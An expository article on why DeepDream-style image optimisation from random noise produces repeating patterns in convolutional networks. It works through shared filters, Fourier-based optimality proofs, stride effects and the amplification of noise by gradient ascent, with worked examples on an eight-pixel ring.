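# Why dreaming from random noise produces repeating patterns in deep convolutional networks

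## What dreaming from noise is and what repeats

Dreaming from noise makes pictures with a neural network trained for another job, usually naming the objects in photographs. A program starts from an image of random pixels, measures how strongly a chosen part of the network responds to it, and changes every pixel slightly to strengthen the response. It repeats the measurement and adjustment many times without changing the network. The general technique, called activation maximisation, can also start from a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, credit the core idea to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. The technique became famous in the summer of 2015, when engineers at Google published pictures made this way under the names Inceptionism and DeepDream.

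The pictures consistently fill up with repeated stripes, eyes or arches. Random noise has no such repeats, and the instruction to strengthen a response does not explicitly require repetition. So the repeats must come from the network, the procedure, or a combination of the two. To determine which, one needs to know what the network computes.

### What a convolutional layer computes

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a filter, perhaps three by three. It lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same with the same nine weights. If X is the image, K the filter and u the constant, the response at position (i, j) is

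H[i, j] = u + Σ K[a, b] · X[i + a, j + b],

where the sum runs over the offsets a and b inside the filter. The response is large where the patch matches the filter, so H amounts to a map of where one small pattern occurs. Such a map is a channel. A layer has many filters and therefore many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of those channels as its input.

Sharing one filter across all positions greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, counts 1,792 adjustable numbers in a layer of 64 three-by-three filters over a colour image, whatever the size of the image. A layer that joined every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 image to every position of an equally large map would need a trillion.

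Weight sharing also gives the layer a symmetry called translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the responses by the same amount. If T shifts an image by some number of pixels and f is the layer, then f(TX) = T f(X). Dive into Deep Learning has a short proof that a layer with shared weights is equivariant and that an equivariant linear layer must share its weights. The second part holds because when a single bright pixel moves one step, the responses must move one step and otherwise stay the same, which requires the weights at the two positions to be equal. The proof assumes an infinite grid. On a real image, the symmetry fails near the borders, where the filter extends past the edge.

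A working network adds rectification, pooling and stride to a stack of such layers. Rectification replaces each negative response with zero, so a bad mismatch counts the same as a mild one. Pooling replaces each small block of responses, often two by two, with its maximum or average. Stride is the number of positions a filter or pooling window moves at a time, and a stride of two halves the width and height of the map.

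Stride and pooling slightly break the symmetry. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* gives the extreme case, where keeping every second value of the signal 1, 0, 1, 0 produces all ones or all zeros, depending on a shift of one pixel. When layers have strides, only shifts by a multiple of the product of all the strides are guaranteed to carry through exactly.

What strides buy is reach. The receptive field of a neuron (one response, at one position, in one channel) is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple stack of layers with filter widths kₗ and strides sₗ:

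r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁.

Two three-by-three convolutions with stride one give a receptive field 5 pixels wide. Adding a two-by-two pooling layer with stride two between them increases the width to 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels. Without strides greater than one, the receptive field grows very slowly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* gives the growth as two pixels per three-by-three layer, so a network needs more than a hundred layers to span an image 224 pixels wide. With larger strides, the last layer of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, has a receptive field of 195 pixels, and the last layer of Inception v3 has one of 1,311 pixels, which is larger than most of its input images.

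These figures are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the neuron and so more influence over it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

Neurons in deeper layers have a larger reach, so they can respond to more complex patterns. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that introduced the Google pictures, describes early layers that respond to edges and corners, middle layers that respond to components such as a door or a leaf, and final layers that respond to whole buildings or trees.

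An inductive bias is a tendency that a model has because of its design and training method, before it is trained on any particular data. The standard example is convolution. A convolutional layer can only compute functions that are local and treat every position alike. This helps it learn from fewer examples when a feature means the same thing wherever it appears, but is a limitation when position matters. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a passport photograph, where a single layer cannot use position to tell an eye near the top from a nostril lower down. This bias applies to the detectors and does not immediately imply that the images which excite them most must have the same symmetry. Much of the disagreement over dreamed images is about whether that inference holds.

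### The update and its three objectives

In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and the images stay as they are. In dreaming, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Write x for the image and L(x) for the quantity to increase, the objective. The gradient ∇L(x) holds one number for each colour value of each pixel, giving how fast L would rise if that value rose. One step of gradient ascent is then

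x ← x + η∇L(x),

where η sets the size of the step. After the step the program runs the new image through the network and computes a new gradient.

What the pictures look like depends heavily on L. Let A[i, j, c] be the response of channel c at position (i, j) in the chosen layer. Three objectives matter here:

- the neuron objective, L(x) = A[i, j, c], for one response at one position;
- the channel objective, L(x) = Σ A[i, j, c], summed over all positions for one filter;
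- the DeepDream objective, L(x) = ½ Σ A[i, j, c]², summed over all positions and all channels of the layer.

Olah and colleagues list all three objectives and used the channel objective for most of the images in their article. With the neuron objective, only pixels inside one receptive field receive a gradient. The other two objectives depend on the whole image.

The DeepDream objective squares each response A. The derivative of ½A² is A, so the push on each response is proportional to the response itself. A response of 10 gets ten times the push of a response of 1. This is what the slogan in *Inceptionism*, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!", means mathematically. The DeepDream tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, instead maximises the plain average of the responses, which pushes weak and strong positive ones equally.

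### The 2015 procedure

Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, wrote the first version in one night in May 2015, according to Miller's *DeepDream*, which draws on conversations with him. The *Inceptionism* post followed in June. On 1 July the same three engineers released their code and announced it in *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2015). Users could choose the layers, the number of iterations and the amount of zoom. The code is a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable commands. Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023, and Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is a copy of the notebook. Each of the notebook's default settings affects the result.

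Dreaming requires a starting image, a network and a layer in that network. The worked example starts from a photograph of the sky, but random noise also works. The default network is GoogLeNet, an early Inception model trained on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. The default layer is in the middle of the network. Lower layers enhance edges and textures, while higher layers produce more complex shapes.

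Before each gradient step, the program shifts the whole image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels along each axis, and pixels pushed off one side reappear on the opposite side. It then computes the gradient of the DeepDream objective, takes the step, and shifts the image back. The engineers called this random shifting jitter. The program also rescales every gradient so that colour values change by an average of 1.5 per step on a scale from 0 to 255. The image therefore changes at full speed from the first step, however weak the responses are at the start.

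The program does this at four image sizes, or octaves, each 1.4 times as wide and high as the one before. For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest version is about 373 pixels wide. The program takes ten steps at that size, enlarges only what those steps added, adds it to the next larger version of the starting image, and takes ten more steps. It repeats this up to the full size, for a total of forty steps.

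The last step is a loop. The program cuts away the outer 5% of the finished picture, stretches the rest to fill the frame, and uses the result as the next starting image. The notebook does this for a hundred frames, by which time the frame covers what was once a patch about six pixels wide. The original image therefore becomes irrelevant along the way, as noted in the notebook's commentary.

Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google reported little about starting from noise. They showed six pictures from a network that a laboratory at MIT had trained on photographs of places, and wrote that with a noise image the result "becomes purely the result of the neural network". They measured nothing and did not compare one noise image with another. In the same post they described a separate use of noise, to bring out a single class such as "banana". This did not work very well until they added an image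 prior, a constraint that keeps neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in natural images. The notebook contains the remark most relevant to repeating patterns: "Some patterns fire more often than others, suggestive of basins of attraction." A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a repeated process ends up in the same place.

The word "purely" is too strong. Starting from noise removes the photograph as a source of content, but the result still depends on the layer, the squared objective, the jitter, the four sizes and the zoom, all of which people chose.

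### Three kinds of repetition

People mean at least three different things when they say that dreamed images repeat. We call the unit that recurs a motif.

A periodic texture has a motif that repeats at a fixed interval, as on wallpaper, so the image matches itself when shifted by that interval, except at the edges. Stripes are the simplest case. The natural measure of this repetition is spatial frequency, the number of times a wave of light and dark repeats across the image. A periodic texture concentrates its variation in a few spatial frequencies, while random noise spreads it over all of them. The strokes and simple ornaments that Mordvintsev and colleagues obtained from lower layers come closest to periodic textures.

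Object parts repeat more loosely. Miller describes Mordvintsev's first image, made from a photograph of a cat, as having two sets of eyes on the head and another set on the haunches. The eyes are not spaced at a fixed interval, so no shift would make the image line up with itself. Finding this kind of repetition requires recognising the eyes and counting them, and a plot of spatial frequencies could miss it altogether.

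People call the images fractal because they show similar detail at every zoom level. Miller connects this with Mordvintsev's decision to run the algorithm at several scales, which produced large and small cat-like creatures side by side. The code supports this explanation. An eye that forms 20 pixels wide at the smallest scale, or octave, is about 55 pixels wide in the finished picture, and the steps at larger sizes can add new 20-pixel eyes on top of it. The TensorFlow tutorial runs the procedure with and without octaves, and the patterns all have the same granularity until octaves make small patterns part of larger ones. This repetition therefore comes largely from a loop that the programmer wrote around the network, and it is weak evidence about the network itself.

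A single image can have all three, such as a row of evenly spaced arches with smaller arches inside them. But an argument that explains stripes may not explain eyes, and several of the proposed explanations work much better for one kind than for another.

### Four explanations and where they part

There are four main explanations:

- Shared filters: the same filter scores every position, so an image that puts the filter's best-matching motif everywhere it fits will beat an image that has it once.
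- Repeated updating: each step strengthens whatever the network already responds to, so slight accidental structure in the noise grows until the fastest-growing pattern has taken over.
- Learned features: the motifs are fragments of the training photographs' subject matter, which is why a network trained on animals yields eyes and one trained on places yields arches.
- Artefacts of the optimisation: with few constraints on the image, gradient ascent drifts into patterns that owe more to strides, pooling and step rules than to anything the network learned to detect.

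These explanations can all be partly true, since one might explain why anything repeats and another why eyes in particular do. But they differ on how much the noise matters. If shared filters fix the best image in advance, a new noise sample should change little except where the motifs appear, whereas if the patterns grow from accidents in the noise, different noise could produce a different pattern.

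The repetition and the objects that repeat may also have different causes, the first in the network's architecture and the second in its training. A network with random, untrained weights should still produce repeats if sharing filters is enough to cause them, but it should produce no eyes or arches if those come from the training photographs.

The two explanations also differ on whether the patterns show how the network handles photographs. If the motifs are learned features, a dreamed eye is a clue to what the network uses when it labels a picture of a dog. If they are artefacts, the network may respond strongly to a pattern unlike anything in real images.

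## The view that shared filters make repeating images optimal

On the shared-filter view, a repeating image scores highest on the chosen objective, so the repeats are a direct result of optimizing that objective rather than a side effect.

A short proof shows that repeating images are optimal for one layer with shared filters and squared responses. The argument for deep networks is looser and depends on what the program holds fixed while it changes the image.

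### Images as sums of waves

The theorem relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of regular waves of light and dark. In an image n pixels wide and high, each wave has two spatial frequencies, v and h, which are the number of times it repeats down and across the image. Together they set the direction and spacing of its stripes. Each wave also has an amplitude, which is the strength of its contrast, and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. When both frequencies are zero, the wave is a uniform shade.

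An image's energy is the sum of its squared pixel values, with mid-grey counted as zero, and its norm is the square root of that energy. Writing the image as a sum of waves leaves the energy unchanged, so we can calculate the share at each frequency.

Waves are useful here because a convolutional filter cannot turn one frequency into another. The filter's output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of its input, and shifted copies of a wave always add up to a wave of the same frequency. The filter can therefore change only the wave's amplitude and phase. The square of the factor by which it multiplies the amplitude is the filter's power at that frequency. A filter preserves frequency in this way only if it applies the same weights at every position and the image has no edges. The usual way to remove the edges is to let the image wrap around, so that a filter running off the right side comes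 back in on the left.

### The best input to one shared filter

Six years before DeepDream, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, used gradient steps on the input to find the image that most excited each neuron of a convolutional network. The images were often sinusoids, which are smooth, regular stripes, and the position of the stripes made little difference to the neuron's response. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) proved a version of this observation in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

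Their unit applies one filter f, k pixels wide and high, at every position of an n by n patch x. It squares each response and adds up the squares:

p(x) = Σ (f ∗ x)[i, j]².

If the patch is the whole image, this is the DeepDream objective for a layer with a single channel, apart from the factor of a half. Raising the contrast would raise the score without limit, so Saxe and colleagues compare only images of norm one. Their Theorem 2.1 is that, with wrap-around, a best input is

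x[m, s] = (√2 / n) · cos(2πvm/n + 2πhs/n + φ),

where (v, h) is the frequency at which the filter has the most power and φ, the phase, can be anything.

The theorem holds for any filter whose strongest frequency is not zero, including one made of random weights. A random filter has slightly more power at one frequency than at the others, and the best image puts all its energy at that frequency, so it repeats rather than looking random.

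For the proof, write C for the matrix that applies the filter at every position, so that each row holds the same weights, shifted along. The score is then ‖Cx‖², a quadratic function of the image. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) analyse the best inputs to quadratic functions on a sphere, which is the same as fixing the norm. For this score, the best input is the eigenvector of CᵀC with the largest eigenvalue, an eigenvector being an input that the matrix only rescales. Since the filter sends each wave to a wave of the same frequency, the waves are eigenvectors and the filter's powers are the eigenvalues. If P(v, h) is the power at each frequency and E(v, h) the share of the image's energy there, then

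p(x) = Σ P(v, h) · E(v, h), with Σ E(v, h) = 1.

This is a weighted average of the powers, so it can't exceed the largest power. An image reaches that maximum by putting all its energy at the strongest frequency. Because pixel values are real numbers, each frequency must appear with its mirror image (−v, −h), and the pair makes a cosine.

The phase is free because shifting the stripes shifts the responses with them, leaving the sum of their squares unchanged. Complex cells in the visual cortex are similarly insensitive to phase, which *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs* (2018) illustrates with the energy model of such a cell. On this account, a new sample of noise could move the stripes but not change their spacing or direction.

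If several frequencies tie for a filter's highest power, however, any mixture of those waves is also optimal. For example, a filter that looks the same after a quarter turn responds equally to vertical and horizontal stripes, so a grid that combines them does as well as either.

### Eight pixels on a ring

A ring of eight pixels can illustrate the whole argument. The filter [1, 0, −1] takes each pixel and subtracts the pixel two places further on. Its power at frequencies 0 to 4 is 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, and frequencies 5 to 7 mirror 3 to 1. A uniform ring (frequency 0) and a ring that alternates light and dark at every pixel (frequency 4) give no response, because pixels two apart are equal. A wave of period four (frequency 2) gives the strongest response, because pixels two apart are exact opposites.

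The table compares three images, all of norm one. The copy of the filter is [1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] divided by √2. The first wave is [1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0] divided by 2. The second wave is the first shifted by half a pixel, [1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1] divided by √8.

| Image | Sum of squared responses | Sum of rectified responses | Highest single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the filter | 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
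| Period-four wave | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Same wave, moved half a pixel | 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

The single copy scores 3 because only half its energy is at frequency 2. The other half is at frequencies 1 and 3, where the filter has half the power. Random noise, whose energy is spread over all frequencies, scores 2 on average.

The period-four wave is also two copies of the filter placed end to end. Each copy has half the energy and would contribute 1.5 on its own, giving the same total of 3 as before. The extra 1 comes from the joins, where the filter covers the end of one copy and the start of the next. The response there is strongly negative, so its square adds to the total. In this case, the benefit of repetition comes from how the copies fit together as well as from how many there are.

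The last column shows the neuron objective, which reverses the order. The filter's response at one position is highest when all the image's energy is there, because stripes elsewhere on the ring use up energy without raising that response. No image of norm one scores above 1.41.

Repetition therefore comes from summing responses over positions, not from the network's symmetry alone. If the objective were instead the highest response anywhere on the ring, it would still treat all positions alike, but under a fixed norm the best image would be a single copy of the pattern, placed anywhere.

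Whether a repeating image is optimal also depends on what the program sums. If it sums the filter's raw responses, positive and negative together, then on a wrap-around image each pixel is multiplied by each weight exactly once. The total is the sum of the weights times the sum of the pixels, plus a constant, so a patterned image scores no better than a plain one of the same overall brightness. With [1, 0, −1] the weights sum to zero, so every image scores zero. The channel objective in the form Σ A[i, j, c] therefore favours a pattern only if there is a nonlinearity in the layer itself or in an earlier one. Rectification is enough, because negative responses then no longer cancel positive ones. In the table's middle column the moved wave reaches 2.83, the highest rectified sum that any norm-one image on this ring can reach.

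This cancellation probably lowers recognition accuracy. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, tested two-stage networks with random filters on Caltech-101, a set of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 8.8% when the network averaged responses without rectifying them, 33.7% with rectification, and 62.9% with both rectification and contrast normalisation. Full training raised the last figure only to 65.5%. The 8.8% was probably so low because averaging signed responses removes most of the information about which pattern was there.

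### Edges, blurs and random filters

One of the two conditions in Theorem 2.1 that matter for dreaming is that the filter's strongest frequency must not be zero. A filter with only positive weights, which blurs the image, responds most to a uniform bright area, so its best input has no repeating pattern.

The other condition is wrap-around, but real networks often apply a filter only where it fits entirely inside the image, which Saxe and colleagues call valid convolution. Their Theorem 2.2 shows that in this case some sinusoid comes within K/n of the best possible score, where K = 4k³‖f‖² and ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The error shrinks as the image grows because the two kinds of convolution differ only near the edges, which hold a smaller share of the energy in a larger image.

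The strength of this guarantee depends on the sizes of the filter and the image. For a three-by-three filter and an image 224 pixels wide, the shortfall is at most about 0.48‖f‖². That bound is meaningful because the best wave scores at least ‖f‖², the filter's average power, with wrap-around. For small patches, the bound is too loose to be useful. With a six-by-six filter on a patch 20 pixels wide, the bound K/n is 43‖f‖², but no norm-one input can score more than 36‖f‖².

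The paper's own illustration uses those last sizes, so the theorem does not apply to it. Saxe and colleagues drew six random 6-by-6 filters and computed the best 20-by-20 input for each, with and without wrap-around. They describe the features these units are sensitive to as Gabor-like, after a standard model of a short run of stripes that fades out at its edges. Some fading makes sense without wrap-around, because fewer filter positions cover the border pixels and energy placed there adds less to the unit's response. The relevant result for dreaming is that these six filters have stripes as their best inputs even though they are untrained.

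Training can make the filters themselves more like stripes. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) studies networks trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. It proves that sinusoidal first-layer filters achieve the best possible training score for a simple convolutional network with squaring, given signals whose statistics are the same at every position. The features then measure the image's power at several frequencies, and the input that most activates each filter is the same sinusoid as the filter. The theorem is about weights, not dreamed images, but it uses the same fact, that a convolution with shared weights acts on each frequency separately.

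Saxe and colleagues were mainly interested in recognition. Jarrett and colleagues had found that a one-layer network with random filters reached 53% on Caltech-101, against 54.2% after training, and Saxe's group wanted to know why random weights did so well. They proposed that convolution followed by squaring and summing already selects frequencies and ignores small shifts. To test this, they compared random networks that share a filter across positions with random networks that use a different filter at each position, using 11 architectures. Sharing raised accuracy by an average of 3.8% on NORB (photographs of toys) and 1.5% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), both in greyscale.

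These gains are small. The networks without sharing still beat a classifier working on raw pixels, so most of the random networks' performance did not come from convolution. Training also helped in every architecture. On CIFAR-10 the best trained network reached 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%, though many trained networks did worse than random networks of a better design. On the full NORB task a larger random network reached 95.2%, against 97.2% for the best method in the paper's comparison. The accuracy results suggest that frequency selection is real and mildly useful, but they are weak evidence about dreaming because a network can classify well or badly regardless of what its optimal inputs look like.

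### Several layers

A deep network applies filters to the outputs of other filters. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) showed in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that the wave argument carries over almost unchanged to a deep network without nonlinearities. They were studying adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that alter a network's answer, and wanted to know which changes a convolutional network magnifies most.

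The singular vectors of a linear network are orthogonal input directions, each of which the network stretches by a fixed amount. The one it stretches most is the unit-norm input with the largest sum of squared outputs. The DeepDream objective on the network's last layer is half this sum, so the same vector is also the unit-norm image that maximizes the objective.

Tsuzuku and Sato's Proposition 1 is that a convolutional layer with wrap-around padding treats each frequency separately, using a small matrix to mix the channels at that frequency. In a stack of such layers with stride one, the matrices at each frequency multiply. Each singular vector of the stack can therefore be a single wave with its own strength and phase in each input channel (Proposition 2). In a colour photograph, such a wave would appear as coloured stripes. Two further propositions extend the result to normalisation layers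 and to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Depth can make the preference for one frequency much sharper. If the ring's filter [1, 0, −1] is applied twice, the powers become 0, 4, 16, 4, 0. After ten layers, the period-four wave has 1,024 times the power of the waves at neighbouring frequencies. This is an extreme case, because a real network has a different filter in each layer, and the filters may be strongest at different frequencies.

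Stride complicates the result. When a layer keeps only every second response, two waves that agree at the kept positions become indistinguishable, and the layer adds them together. By Proposition 5, if a layer has stride s and the image width N is a multiple of s, each of the layer's singular vectors is a mixture of at most s² waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s.

Such a mixture equals a slow wave multiplied by a pattern that repeats every s pixels. The argument from shifts gives the same form for a whole linear stack, with s replaced by the product of the strides. If that product is 16, the pattern must still repeat under this theory, but it can have any content that fits in a 16 by 16 square and need not be plain stripes.

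Stride also makes the score depend on the wave's phase. On the ring with stride two, the wave [1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0], divided by 2, keeps its full score of 4 because all its nonzero responses fall on the kept positions. Shifting the wave by one pixel moves those responses to the dropped positions and reduces the score to zero.

Dreamed images only partly match this linear account. Maximizing the whole-layer objective in a linear network would produce one repeating pattern across the entire image. The strokes and ornaments that Mordvintsev and colleagues got from low layers come close to this. Higher layers produced eyes and animals, often several kinds in one picture, which don't look like a single wave or a small family of waves.

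### Counting copies in a deep detector

A separate argument does not need linearity. It applies to a deep network with rectification and pooling, and assumes for the moment that the network has no bias terms, the constants that filters add to their responses. Doubling the contrast of an image then doubles every response. Suppose that one copy of a motif, such as an eye, on a plain grey background has norm one and produces a total response R. A second image contains k copies on the same background, far enough apart that no neuron's receptive field touches two of them.

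To keep the norm at one, each copy has to have its contrast cut by a factor of √k, because k copies hold k times the energy. Each then produces R/√k. What happens next depends on the objective:

- When the program sums rectified responses, k copies give k · R/√k = √k · R, so sixteen copies score four times as much as one.
- When it sums squared responses, each copy contributes a k-th of the original, and k copies tie exactly with one.
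- When it maximises a single response, k copies reduce the score by a factor of √k.

The channel objective is thus higher for many faint copies than for one strong copy, whatever the motif. Under a fixed norm, the DeepDream objective is the same for both, at least when the copies do not touch. The ring has a stronger result for squared responses only because its copies touch.

Bias terms change this calculation. A negative bias works as a threshold, and faint copies may fall below it. Suppose that one copy at full contrast gives a neuron an input of 10, and that the neuron responds only by the amount above 1. With k copies, the summed response is k(10/√k − 1) = 10√k − k. This is 9 for one copy, reaches its maximum of 25 at twenty-five copies, and falls to 0 at a hundred. The best image still repeats, but only a limited number of times. If the program squares the responses before adding them,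 the total is (10 − √k)², which is largest for a single copy, so a threshold breaks the tie in the DeepDream objective against repetition.

That result would count against this view if dreaming worked under a fixed norm, since DeepDream images are crowded with motifs. But the 2015 procedure limited each pixel separately, by keeping its colour values between 0 and 255. Adding a second eye in an empty part of the image therefore takes no contrast away from the first. Twice as many copies score twice as much, whether the score sums the responses or their squares, and a threshold makes no difference because every copy is at full strength. The total keeps rising until the copies start to interfere with each other.

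The ring gives the same result when the only constraint is that each pixel lies between −1 and 1. The squared responses sum to 6 for a single copy, [1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0], and to 32 for the full pattern, [1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1]. The highest single response is 2 in both, so the repeats no longer lower the neuron objective, but they do not raise it either.

The case for repetition is strongest when the objective sums over positions and the only constraint on the image is a limit on its pixel values. Even a class score can partly be such a sum. GoogLeNet averages each of its final channels over all positions before classifying the image, so a second banana elsewhere in the picture can raise the score for "banana".

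The counting argument doesn't require regular spacing or identical copies. If two different motifs excite a channel equally well, a mixture of them does as well as either alone. The argument therefore fits loosely repeated eyes better than the regular repetition of wallpaper. It also doesn't explain which motif appears, since any pattern that excites the channel would do, whether or not it looks like something recognizable.

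### The objection that real networks are not linear

The networks used for dreaming are nonlinear. Rectification and max pooling mix frequencies, so the step in the proof where each wave keeps its frequency fails. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks, and they tested trained, nonlinear ones directly.

They added a single faint wave to ImageNet photographs, using the same frequency for every photograph and network, and counted how often each network's classification changed. In GoogLeNet, the default network for DeepDream, a wave of at most 10 steps on the 255-step brightness scale changed the classification of 34.6% of the photographs, while random noise within the same limit changed 8.2%. In three other networks, the figures were between 36.8% and 49.7% for the wave and between 8.5% and 11.5% for noise. Doubling the limit raised GoogLeNet's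 figures to 62.3% and 14.9%. Mid-range frequencies were the most effective.

The comparison somewhat favors the wave, because Tsuzuku and Sato chose the frequency that worked best on average but did not select the noise. The effect also varied between tasks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a wave changed at most 0.4% of the answers in three networks and 90.2% in a fourth. Two of the designs resisted the waves better than the others, and Tsuzuku and Sato attributed this to max pooling.

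Sensitivity to single waves therefore persists through the nonlinearities, to an extent that depends on the network. But a changed label doesn't mean that any channel responded more strongly. Stripes can change a label as easily by weakening the evidence for the right class as by exciting some channel, and only the excitation matters for dreaming.

*Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) provides a closer test, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity instead of photographs. It applies activation maximisation to a network that classifies these recordings as male or female. For 100 filters in each of six convolutional layers, the researchers synthesised the signal that most excited the filter and plotted its power at each frequency. The theorem would lead one to expect clear peaks in the first layer, where the network is closest to linear, but power there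 fell smoothly with frequency, as it does in ordinary recordings. Deeper layers showed some preference, mostly for the slow rhythms called theta and alpha.

This counts against a simple reading of the theorem, though it has more than one possible explanation. The network's objective and nonlinearities differ from those in the proof, and a search that stops early or stays close to realistic signals may never get near the best input. The theorem identifies the best image but doesn't show whether gradient ascent from noise will reach it.

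Three parts of the argument still hold when the network is nonlinear. Shifting an image still shifts the responses, except for effects from edges and strides, so a motif that works in one place works in others. Summing over positions still favours more copies of the motif when adding them carries no penalty. And if an image repeats exactly, with wrap-around and a period that the strides divide evenly, then every response in the network repeats with it, as does the gradient, so following the gradient preserves the repetition. The highest-scoring image with a given period is therefore a point where gradient ascent can stop, though an image without that repetition may still score higher.

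With nonlinearities, the best motif no longer has to be a wave. A deep channel's best motif depends on the weights in all the layers beneath it, and filter sharing does not make that motif an eye.

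## The view that repeated updates amplify noise into a pattern

A dreaming program changes the image in small steps and stops when the response passes a threshold or the steps run out, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes. The final image may therefore not be the best-scoring one. On the amplification view, the repeats arise during these steps, as the fastest-growing pattern in the noise comes to dominate the image.

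Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrated the feedback with a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. One pass makes the cloud look more like a bird, so the network's response to birds increases and the next pass pushes harder in the same direction. For noise and a single filter, simple arithmetic gives the exact speed of this feedback.

### How fast each wave grows

Take the score ‖Cx‖² again, where C is the matrix that applies one filter at every position of the image x. Its gradient is 2CᵀCx, so one step of gradient ascent is

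x ← x + 2ηCᵀCx.

The waves are eigenvectors of CᵀC, and their eigenvalues are the filter's powers. Each step therefore multiplies a wave by 1 + 2ηP, where P is the filter's power at that wave's frequency, and t steps multiply it by (1 + 2ηP)ᵗ. The DeepDream objective has an extra factor of a half, which makes the multiplier 1 + ηP per step. The steps change each wave's strength at a rate that depends on the filter, but they don't change its spacing or position.

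On the ring of eight pixels, the filter [1, 0, −1] has power 4 for the period-four wave, 2 for its neighbours and 0 for the rest. With η = 0.25, each step multiplies these waves by 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Ten steps multiply the period-four wave by 59,049 and its neighbours by 1,024. If they started equally strong, the period-four wave is now about 58 times as strong as each neighbour.

For noise that starts with the same energy at every frequency, the period-four wave's share of the total energy rises like this:

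| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of energy | 25% | 50% | 71% | 85% | 97% | 99.9% |

The same process looks different pixel by pixel. For this filter, multiplying by CᵀC is the same as applying the filter [−1, 0, 2, 0, −1]. With η = 0.25, each step doubles a pixel's value and then subtracts half the sum of the two pixels that lie two places away. Suppose that the ring starts grey except for one bright pixel with value 1. After one step that pixel has value 2, and the pixels two places away on either side have value −0.5. After three steps the ring is

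11, 0, −6.5, 0, 3, 0, −6.5, 0.

The bright pixel has darkened two others, which in turn have brightened the pixel on the far side of the ring. After ten steps, that pixel's value is 93% of the first one's. The starting image had one bright pixel and no repeats, so the repetition here comes entirely from the updates.

Mathematicians have long used this procedure, called power iteration, to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They start with a random vector, multiply it by the matrix, rescale it, and repeat. The vector turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, provided the starting vector has a nonzero component along it, as a random vector does with probability one. Gradient ascent multiplies by I + 2ηCᵀC instead of CᵀC, where I is the matrix that leaves every image unchanged. The new matrix has the same eigenvectors in the same order, but repeated multiplication separates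 them more slowly. On the ring, the period-four wave grows relative to its neighbours by a factor of 1.5 per step, compared with 2 for power iteration.

How long this takes depends on the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the next. The small ring has a wide gap because very few waves fit on it. On a ring of 224 pixels, the same filter is strongest at frequency 56, but it has 99.9% as much power at frequency 57. After forty steps with η = 0.25, every wave between frequencies 51 and 61 has still grown at least half as much as the strongest. Together these waves form stripes about four pixels apart that line up over a short stretch and then drift out of step, so a run that stops early leaves patches of stripes. The best image for this filter under the optimality theorem is instead one perfect wave from end to end.

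Because the 2015 program rescaled its gradients, the effective η was large while the responses were weak and shrank as the responses grew. Every wave has the same η within a step, so rescaling doesn't change the order of the growth factors, but later steps separate the waves less than early ones do. The size and number of steps therefore affect the picture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes both as settings the user still has to choose.

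### Turing patterns

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar process to explain how a uniform tissue could develop spots or stripes. In the standard version, two substances spread through the tissue. The activator spreads slowly and promotes the production of both, while the inhibitor spreads fast and suppresses the activator. Where there is slightly more activator by chance, the tissue makes more of both substances. The activator builds up there, while the inhibitor spreads outward and suppresses the activator in the surrounding tissue. Another spot can form only beyond the inhibitor's reach, which spaces the spots fairly evenly.

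*Modern Perspectives on Near-Equilibrium Analysis of Turing Systems* (Krause, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) reviews the mathematics. A small disturbance of the uniform state can be written as a sum of waves, each growing or shrinking as e^(λt) with its own rate λ. A Turing instability means that a uniform disturbance dies away while at least one wave grows. As in dreaming, a wave can grow only if the initial disturbance contains it. When many waves can grow, they compete, and the growth rates alone do not determine the final spacing. *Beyond activator-inhibitor networks* (2018) gives an example with 18 growing waves. The eleventh grows fastest, so one would expect it to emerge first. Once a wave has emerged, nonlinear effects suppress the rest.

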